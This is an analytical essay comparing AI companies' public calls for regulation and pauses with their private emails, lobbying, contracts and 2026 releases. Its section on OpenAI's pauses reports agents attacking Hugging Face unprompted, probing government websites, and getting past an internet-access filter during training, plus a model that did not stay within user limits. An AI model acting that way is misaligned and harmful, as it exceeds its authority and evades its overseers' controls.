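In early 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, wrote in his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked every government to regulate its development. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the post to the week of 6 March.

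Altman proposed that companies regularly show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, developers might have to work only on computers with no network connection, and a person might have to approve each step of a program's self-improvement. Governments would give generous research funding to groups that complied. He wanted rules that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and did not ask anyone to stop.

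On 25 May Altman emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf, and said the project would support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. The exchange appears in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, from Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that collects emails from court filings.

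Altman appears to have been hedging. He doubted that restraint would work and wanted a laboratory he trusted to be ready. The email does not contradict the post, which had asked for public money for responsible developers. Readers in March could not have known that Altman might soon be one of those developers, but he may not have known it either.

According to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman wrote in a second email, on 24 June, that the laboratory's mission would be to create the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement". The two men had apparently discussed a public letter on regulation. Altman proposed releasing it once the laboratory was under way, with a message saying that "now that we are doing this" he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. Musk agreed to all of Altman's proposals.

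Altman had published his ideas on constraints more than three months earlier. The planned message would have suggested that his concern grew out of the laboratory's work, but he was holding the letter back until that work had begun. The email fits two possible motives. He may have thought that the founder of a working laboratory would persuade more people, and he did expect support for the letter to grow after its release. He may also have wanted to hire researchers before anyone debated limits on their work.

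OpenAI announced itself as a nonprofit that December. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) published, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that the organisation needed to have the best AI results every year, expand its cluster from 600 processors to 5,000 and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". This kind of preparation to break away from competitors undermines a halt. However, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000 processors, so OpenAI was far behind at the time.

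The founders also privately expected to become less open. In January 2016, Sutskever told Musk and Altman that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes Musk's reply, "Yup". Two months later another co-founder, Greg Brockman, drafted an answer for Wired magazine that said much the same about the long term but didn't mention recruitment. If OpenAI sent the draft, it disclosed the long-term plan to the magazine.

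OpenAI says it later changed its structure because it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. In May 2026, defending OpenAI against a lawsuit by Musk, Altman testified that becoming a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours without ruling on their merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so it did not decide whether OpenAI broke its founding promises.

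Both sides in the lawsuit chose which emails to publish. OpenAI released the 2017 messages to show that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company, so those messages are a poor guide to how often the founders discussed safety. The emails are genuine and good evidence of what the founders planned, but they do not show what Altman would have done if governments had passed the rules he asked for in March 2015.

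### Google's chatbot

Before 2023, Google's caution consisted mostly of withholding technology, including its conversational AI models, from the general public. In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, CNBC reported that Google executives had told staff the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because mistakes would do more damage to its reputation. In January 2023, The New York Times described an internal slide presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public on 21 March.

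Google told the newspaper that it was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was helpful and safe. Journalists had seen the slides, so their report is better evidence than an anonymous account of the company's mood, but other people cannot check the rest of the presentation.

Google most likely changed its mind. The new information that winter was mainly about competition, since ChatGPT had shown that the public wanted a chatbot and would tolerate its errors. Google may have concluded that it had overestimated the danger, or it may have accepted the same danger for a larger reward. Outsiders could at least see the new policy within weeks, because it led to a public product.

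Google's earlier restraint may also have owed less to caution than it seemed. In her book on OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his staff to pool their computing power for one giant model. Google's leaders took up the idea only when ChatGPT alarmed them. Neglecting a technology looks the same as being careful with it, at least until a competitor succeeds. Google had also not asked anyone else to wait, so this is a weaker example of a dual track than Musk's, which included an explicit request to competitors.

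### The pause letter and xAI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. MIT Technology Review's *What's changed since the "pause AI" letter six months ago?* (2023) implies a date of 22 March. Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of others were among the first signers, according to *Elon Musk signs open letter calling for a pause on AI training* (Capelouto, 2023). More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

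Musk founded an AI company, xAI, the same month. Press reports based on a company filing in Nevada date its incorporation to 9 March, about two weeks before the letter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a running report on the 2026 trial, puts the letter shortly before the incorporation. The filing is probably more reliable, but either way Musk was clearly planning a competitor to the laboratories he was asking to pause.

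In April, news reports based on unnamed sources said Musk had bought about 10,000 of the processors used to train AI models. An email that came out in a lawsuit against Twitter, which he owned, confirms that he was buying processors, though not how many. On 15 May, less than eight weeks after the letter, he wrote that "the GPU purchases are necessary" but that xAI should pay for them. He added that Twitter would benefit, because it needed machine learning to recommend posts.

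None of this broke the terms of the letter. Buying processors is not training a model, and xAI announced its first model, Grok-1, only in November, after the six months were over. By xAI's own figures, Grok-1 was weaker than GPT-4. But whether or not Musk was sincere, he gave up nothing by signing, because xAI had no model and the letter only ruled out training one better than GPT-4 for six months. If the leading laboratories had stopped, xAI could have used the time to catch up.

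That June, Musk said he had never thought anyone would agree to the pause, but had wanted to put his view on record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). In July he said xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*). Asked at the trial why he had not disclosed the company when he signed, he replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter". When his lawyers emphasised the dangers of AI, the judge told them that their client, "despite these risks", was creating a company in the same field (Fortune, 2026).

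Musk's remark in June is not an admission that he did not mean what he signed, though critics could take it as one. People often sign petitions that they expect to fail. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter and had no AI company to protect, also said later that he had not expected it to stop the companies. If Musk expected the letter to fail, he cannot have been counting on it to hold back his competitors, and founding xAI was a hedge.

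Musk's silence is harder to excuse, because someone who is only hedging has good reason to say so. Had he said in March that he was starting a company in case the pause failed, the other signers and the laboratories could have decided how much weight to give his signature. Either hedging or deception could explain his conduct. An email from that month about what xAI would do if the laboratories agreed to pause could show which, but none has become public.

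### OpenAI's calls for rules and its lobbying

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should set up an agency to license the most powerful AI models. A few days later he, Brockman and Sutskever published an essay calling for international oversight of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They also wrote that companies should be free to develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits.

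In June 2023, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act, which places the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. TIME had obtained the documents from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default.

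OpenAI said that European policymakers had asked for its views, that the draft law had changed a great deal since then, and that it continued to support the EU's aims. OpenAI wrote the paper before ChatGPT existed and about eight months before Altman's testimony, so its leaders could have changed their minds in between. But Altman was still resisting the law in May 2023. He told reporters that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave.

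*Artificial Guarantees*, a list of contradictions by AI companies compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, sets OpenAI's stated support for regulation beside the words "Lobby the EU to reduce AI regulations". The two positions conflict much less in detail than in these general terms, because OpenAI asked for strict rules on systems more powerful than any that existed and lighter rules on the ones it was selling. This is consistent, but a company would also ask for this if it wanted a reputation for supporting regulation with none of the burden. ControlAI also criticises Altman for once saying AI could mean "lights out for all of us" and later naming harm to industries as his worst fear, though he could just as well have changed his view.

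A company's response to a proposed binding rule is a better test. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and said that such rules should come from the federal government. Former employees replied that the existing federal proposals would neither protect whistleblowers nor stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe, and that OpenAI knew this. A company may sincerely prefer one national law to fifty different state laws, but this is a weaker reason to oppose a state bill when no national law is expected soon.

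In August 2025 Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, helped to launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees whose backers had committed more than $100 million. The group said it wanted one national framework for AI instead of a patchwork of state laws, and it later campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Brockman donated as an individual, just as employees signed the July 2026 statement as individuals, but a president and co-founder has far more say over a company's policy than an engineer.

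Judging by the documents, OpenAI's conduct in Europe was advocacy with a narrow scope. It is not clear that anyone at the company was lying, or even that its chief executive and its lobbyists disagreed. A critic who calls it deception would need evidence that OpenAI did not want the rules on future systems either. Its opposition to the California bill suggests this, because the bill was aimed at very large models, but OpenAI's stated reason for opposing it could also be true.

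### Anthropic's early restraint and its plan for a larger model

Altman thanked Dario Amodei in particular for reading drafts of his 2015 posts. Amodei later became vice president of research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 because he felt its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and founded Anthropic with several colleagues.

In March 2023 Anthropic published a statement of its views on safety. The company argued that researchers needed large models to study the most serious risks, and that it must make every effort to keep this research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It said it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it was deploying Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

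Amodei described the same decision two years later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He recalled delaying Claude's release by about six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because Anthropic was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to "kick off a race". He thought the delay had real commercial consequences. Both accounts come from Anthropic, but the written one dates from soon after the events. If Claude was ready for customers in 2022, the delay was a costly signal, because Anthropic gave up the chance to be first.

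In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on fundraising documents in which Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day and expected to spend $1 billion on it over eighteen months. Anthropic told investors in the documents that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

Anthropic had said openly that it would build large models, so Kennedy's public promise to stay ready to test is a closer comparison than Eisenhower's secret experiments. But safety research requires only a model near the frontier, not a lead that nobody can close. The public statement and the investor documents gave different reasons for the same work. The documents are not necessarily more honest, because a company has as much reason to exaggerate its ambition to investors as its caution to the public. Brunsson would expect an organisation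 to tell each audience what that audience wants to hear.

Some of Anthropic's early supporters believed that it had promised more. Dustin Moskovitz, an investor, reportedly understood that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled that a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 left him with a similar impression, that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only its second-best model to the public. Anthropic employees later said this was a priority at the time but never an explicit commitment. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier. ControlAI quotes Anthropic's claim that the next model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "raises the industry bar".

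This charge is based on people's recollections, some of them second-hand, and nobody has published a written promise. Amodei may have stated an intention that his listeners took for a commitment, or he may have changed his mind after ChatGPT started the race that Anthropic had hoped not to start. He may also have left a useful misunderstanding uncorrected. We can't tell which of these happened from an investor's memory, although the more people who independently formed the same impression, the less likely it is that they all misheard.

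Critics also accuse Anthropic of weakening the laws it claimed to want. ControlAI contrasts Anthropic's calls for governments to create testing and auditing regimes with its lobbying on California's proposed audits, and says Anthropic wanted companies to face fines only after a catastrophe. Anthropic did ask California's legislators to change SB 1047 so that the state could enforce it only after harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI still opposed it. Anthropic's conduct suggests that it wanted a weaker law rather than no law.

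### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy in September 2023. The policy set levels of danger, modelled on the safety grades of biological laboratories, and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised that if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up, regardless of what competitors did.

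Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, apparently in early 2025, that other companies had followed with their own policies within months. He contrasted Anthropic's record with theirs and said that "so far, fingers crossed", its commitments had held up pretty well. Critics disagreed, pointing out that later versions of the policy had dropped some promises, such as defining the next level of danger before training models at the current one. They also said Anthropic had not openly acknowledged this. Some cited unnamed people familiar with the leadership's thinking, who said the policy's wording had little effect on decisions.

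In February 2026 Anthropic removed the unilateral promise to pause. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the new policy commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Tegmark told Axios that all the AI companies had given in to their incentives, and that Anthropic was the most striking case because its people "always talk such a big game about safety".

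The company's argument is serious, and Tarn's director could make it too, but it was just as strong in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors and still made the promise. Its leaders may have hoped that other companies and governments would adopt binding versions, and given up when that did not happen. Or the promise may have been easy to make while the dangerous levels were far off and harder to keep as they came closer. Amodei had said at the Council that Anthropic's models might reach the third level that year, when the policy would demand much stricter security. Internal forecasts of whether a coming model would have triggered a pause would help to decide between these explanations, but they are not public.

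Anthropic announced the change, whereas Soviet leaders in the summer of 1961 secretly abandoned their promise and kept the credit for it. The revision is therefore best read as a change of mind. Anthropic still keeps whatever it gained from the promise before the announcement, including staff who joined because of it. Outsiders cannot tell whether its leaders would ever have honoured the original promise, because Anthropic never publicly reported reaching the point at which it would have had to stop.

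In the same weeks, Anthropic did lose business by refusing to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic's refusal suggests that its leaders will sometimes give up business on principle, though Claude also rose to the top of Apple's download charts. But the refusal concerned what customers may do with a model, so it is only indirect evidence about whether Anthropic would stop building a more powerful one.

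Anthropic's new promise to delay is unusual because it binds the company only while it believes it is well ahead. If every AI company made the same promise and judged its position accurately, at most one would have to delay at any time, and in a close race none would. Tarn, by contrast, promised to stop if the other laboratories stopped, so its promise would bind all of them if they all made it.

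## AI companies in 2026: calls to slow down, releases and a stock-market listing

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development while their companies kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, so it had to describe its business in a document in which false statements carry legal liability.

| Date in 2026 | Calls for caution and acts of restraint | Preparation, releases and finance |
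|---|---|---|
| 1 June | | Anthropic submits a confidential draft prospectus |
| 4 June | Anthropic supports a pause if rivals in several countries join | |
| 12 August | | Musk's company releases Grok 4.6 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | |
| 3 September | | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
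| Late September | OpenAI pauses more work and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| Mid-October to 18 November | | Google releases four Gemini 4 models |
| 26 October | Anthropic discloses a training delay in its prospectus | The same prospectus sets out vast computing contracts |
| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| November | | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 |
| 19 November | | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
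| 30 November | Amodei publishes a second essay and OpenAI asks for limits on superintelligence | |

### From a conditional pause to a slower pace

On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent American regulators a draft prospectus. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, a paper on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build the next generation of AI. The paper traces the company's own work from 2021, when people wrote all the code, to agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, for which Anthropic gave no date, is "closing the loop", when agents could build and train models.

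According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic supported a pause in development only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms. Unlike Tarn's director, Anthropic did not say which labs or countries would have to stop, though Chinese and American companies would presumably both have to agree. The technology blog Tech Trenches called this a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because one of its rivals would always refuse. That may be right, but a company that sincerely wanted a joint halt and expected to lose by stopping alone would make the same offer.

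Amodei also published an essay that month urging governments to act. Amodei argued that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, had shown that AI was now a tool of national strategy, and that biological risks might come next.

In September, Amodei (2026) asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

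He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little from studying them in the extra time. By 2026 he thought another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a coherent reason to change his mind, but it also implies that Anthropic had been right to expand for three years and that the time to slow down came only once it was among the leaders.

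Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

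Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The release was consistent with the essay, because Amodei had asked for slower improvement, not an end to launches, and the company had presumably trained the model before he wrote. But the essay set no target rate, so any release would have been consistent with it. To judge whether Anthropic was acting on the essay, an outsider would need to know whether its training had slowed, and could not learn that from a launch date.

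### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board.

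Outside shareholders therefore cannot vote to make Anthropic train faster. They can still sell their shares, but the company's leaders would find it hard to claim later that investors had forced them to race.

In disclosing the risks to its business, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to better protect its intellectual property and the model's weights from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) also reports the delay, along with a warning that the directors' duties to the public might conflict with financial performance.

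Anthropic's spending commitments are far larger than anything in the fundraising documents of 2023. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) over terms that run into 2029. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, an amendment on 2 November put all of Anthropic's contractual obligations at $895.4 billion and estimated another $150 billion to $175 billion in payments without fixed amounts.

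EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, the contractual obligations equal about twenty years of revenue. Revenue was growing quickly, so the company may well be able to pay, but only if that growth continues. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes a warning in the prospectus that slow growth could leave the company short of cash, because customers mostly pay for what they use, while much of the infrastructure costs the same however much they use. Several of Anthropic's cloud suppliers also sell competing AI models.

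A promise to hold back is more believable when the company has made it hard to break, but these contracts make a long pause harder for Anthropic, because it would keep paying for computers while its products fell behind. They don't prove that it plans to race, since it uses the same chips to answer customers' questions and could use them for safety research. But they make any promise to stop for a year less believable than it would have been in 2023.

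Reporters and bloggers disagreed about how frankly Anthropic had described the dangers. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quoted the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and an admission that self-improving models might develop too quickly for the company to evaluate them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that safety might not keep up. But Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, noted that companies commonly list many risks when they go public, and that listing a risk does not mean managers consider it likely.

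Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the opposite view of the prospectus. He thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. He thought it would adopt embedded evaluators on its own, but would carry out the rest of its pacing plan only if the whole industry joined in. He also concluded that its core business plan was to close the loop, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

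### The measures of 30 November

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and limits on the pace of the frontier as a whole. He then listed what Anthropic was already doing on its own.

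Anthropic moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and improve the models' alignment, meaning how reliably they act as people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

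Research on a smaller scale continued. In the essay's notes, Amodei wrote that this work would recover some of the lost time but far from all of it. The Russian magazine Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* is one of the few news reports to mention this.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable, but safety, security and alignment research are exempt. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and said it might get longer. He wanted Congress to require 60 to 90 days, and compared the wait to a control rod slowing the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

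Dozens of Anthropic's technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were moving. Anthropic had also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

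Finally, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to misuse a model. The pause had delayed some launches. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out three weeks earlier, so customers already had the company's newest products when the public learned of the pause.

### The prospectus beside the essay

Tech Trenches argues that investors already knew about the delay when Anthropic presented it to the public in November as leadership on safety. In October, the company had told them that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month.

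The two accounts could describe the same delay. Six weeks is more than a month, and both delays affected pretraining of a new frontier model and were meant to protect its weights. Anthropic could have written both accounts if it decided in October to postpone a November start. But nobody outside the company has confirmed that there was only one delay. Anthropic may have postponed the start twice, first from September to November, for instance, and then again. In that case, the total delay was longer than the one described in either document.

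According to the press reports, Anthropic told investors that the delay was to prevent theft, while Amodei also mentioned alignment. Any company would protect a product worth billions of dollars from thieves, so a delay to prevent theft is weaker evidence of concern for the public than a delay for alignment. An outsider would want to know how much of the six weeks went to each.

The accounts of self-improvement are harder to reconcile. In the essay, Amodei called full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without people, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, Anthropic told investors that its business depended on using AI to build better AI. Both could be true if Anthropic means to automate most of its research but keep people in charge of each new model, and the waiting period would help with that.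 Even so, a company that expects to lose without automation has a strong incentive to define human involvement loosely.

Mowshowitz read the prospectus as making further pacing depend on the industry. Anthropic did more than that in one respect, because the delay, the waiting period and the hold on releases did not depend on anyone else. The June offer did depend on others, as did the February policy, under which Anthropic would delay only while it believed it had a significant lead.

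Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The November essay does not make this clear, although in June Anthropic had seemed to support at least a temporary halt by all parties.

A draft law that leaked in October is better evidence than the prospectus for the claim that Anthropic told different audiences different things. Tech Trenches, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a bill under which only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model. The department would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some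 state rules on AI safety. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

An Anthropic policy official had said within days of the leak that the company would revise the part about state laws. So the company may have changed its mind under criticism, or conceded a point that had become embarrassing. Unlike the draft law, Amodei's speed limit had no legislative text yet, which makes it harder to tell what Anthropic would accept once a committee began to negotiate.

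### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped work twice, each time after its agents had taken actions it had not authorised. On 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

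On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (inference means running a finished model). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

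Days later the Wall Street Journal reported, in a story that Reuters carried, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it had not reliably stayed within the limits its users set. OpenAI gave up more than it would have by postponing an untrained model, because it had already paid for the training and had customers waiting.

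OpenAI might have shelved the model even without any concern for the public, because a model that exceeds its instructions exposes its maker to lawsuits and is hard to sell to a bank. The sacrifice was also brief, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November. If the newer model stays within its limits, the company held back a faulty product until it had a sound one; otherwise, the shelving achieved little except good publicity.

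OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. According to Tech Trenches, Altman and Brockman signed the post and wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They asked every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. Altman called for limits on how intelligent such systems could become "relative to people", but the post did not set a threshold or timetable, or name a body to enforce the limits.

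The limit applies to a kind of system that OpenAI does not claim to have built, as did the strict rules that the same two men proposed in 2023, so nothing OpenAI released that autumn could violate the limit. This is no reason to think Altman was insincere, but the proposal did not require him to give anything up in November.

### Google and xAI

Google's leaders made fewer promises. Tech Trenches mentions that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a "gate" for frontier models in July, and in September Google signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a news report. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs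 of recursive self-improvement". Constantin reports that on 29 November, the day before Amodei asked for a legal limit on self-improvement, Google DeepMind credited it for Gemini's progress.

Google promised less than its rivals, as ExxonMobil did among the oil companies, so it would rank above Anthropic if judged only on the gap between words and conduct. Controls and audits are compatible with fast releases. The pace of those releases also gives Anthropic a serious argument against stopping alone.

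Musk publicly agreed with Anthropic's chief executive that frontier AI development should slow down, posting "Dario is right" after the September essay, as the news agency ANI reported. His company had released Grok 4.6 a month before that, but its computing contracts are harder to reconcile with his post. Between May and October, SpaceXAI signed or amended several agreements to sell Anthropic computing capacity, which Anthropic could use to advance the frontier. SpaceXAI expected to earn about $3.1 billion a month from them once it had delivered all the capacity, probably in December. Musk may have sincerely wanted both the slowdown and the sales, but the post required no sacrifice from him, so it is impossible to tell from it, as with the pause letter of 2023.

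### How much Anthropic gave up

On the generous interpretation, Anthropic accepted a real loss in a close race. If it led the next company by three months, the six weeks it gave up were half its lead. It also took more than a hundred people off improving its models, a loss that continues until they return to that work.

The less generous interpretation is that these measures only sounded expensive. The smaller research projects continued and would make up part of the delay. Pretraining is slow, so any revenue Anthropic loses by starting late will be lost in 2027. Much of the security work would have been worth doing anyway, since it protects the company's trade secrets.

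Under its computing contracts, Anthropic expected the last of SpaceXAI's capacity in December. A training run that started in January could therefore use processors that were unavailable in November, so the company may have lost less by waiting than the length of the delay suggests. There is no evidence that this influenced the decision, or that Anthropic intended to use those processors for pretraining. The original schedule, with the hardware assigned to each run, would settle the matter.

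Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches. The blog points out that the six-week pause in pretraining made headlines, while this four-month delay was followed much later by a defensive post. This counts against the idea that Anthropic restrains itself only for publicity. However, Anthropic could still use Mythos internally, so the delay may have slowed its research less than a six-week pause in pretraining.

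The 14-day wait is the easiest measure to doubt. Amodei thinks the right period is 60 to 90 days. He can consistently want 90 days for the industry and accept 14 for Anthropic, which would fall behind competitors by waiting alone. But two weeks may not slow Anthropic down if staff normally spend that long testing a new model before they trust it with research. The exemption for safety work is another reason for doubt, because a better method of training a model to follow instructions usually also makes the model more useful.

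Some critics thought the burden would fall mainly on other companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argued that rules only companies with many lawyers could follow would let those companies shut out newcomers, and that Amodei had given no thought to who would control the regulators. Tech Trenches notes that a company with $81 billion from its listing can afford audits and waiting periods more easily than a newcomer.

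This is the theory of raising rivals' costs, and it fits the testing requirements better than it fits the speed limit. A waiting period does the most harm to a company whose own models do much of its research, and Anthropic has estimated that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development. Amodei's rules would also apply only at or near the frontier, so a newcomer would not face them until it had nearly caught up, though the delay would hurt it most then.

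### Who could check

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the pause had happened. Outsiders never saw the November start date and will not see the January one, and Anthropic decides when the security and alignment work is good enough. The essay does not say that anyone will record which research jobs use a new model during its first 14 days. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

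The blogger nevertheless believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the October disclosure more credible than an ordinary press release. Since the listing, American securities law has also given executives a reason not to mislead shareholders in essays. The law applies mainly to statements of fact, such as that a date has moved. It does little to hold Anthropic to a plan, and the company is free to decide in January that it is satisfied.

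Customers can check only the hold on general release, because they would notice a new frontier model going on sale. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has since let in could check much more, including whether pretraining has started, if their access is as wide as Amodei promised.

### Timing and the share price

According to Tech Trenches, every warning from Anthropic that year came close to a product launch or a financial event. The June paper came three days after the confidential filing, the September essay ten days before Opus 5.5, and the November essay eleven days after the listing. The author admits that he cannot prove anyone planned the timing.

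The pattern is weaker than it looks because Anthropic was so busy. Between 12 September and 30 November, the company released models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its public prospectus on 26 October and listed on 19 November. Of those 80 days, 69 fell within eleven days of one of these events, so an essay published on a random day in that period would very probably have seemed well timed.

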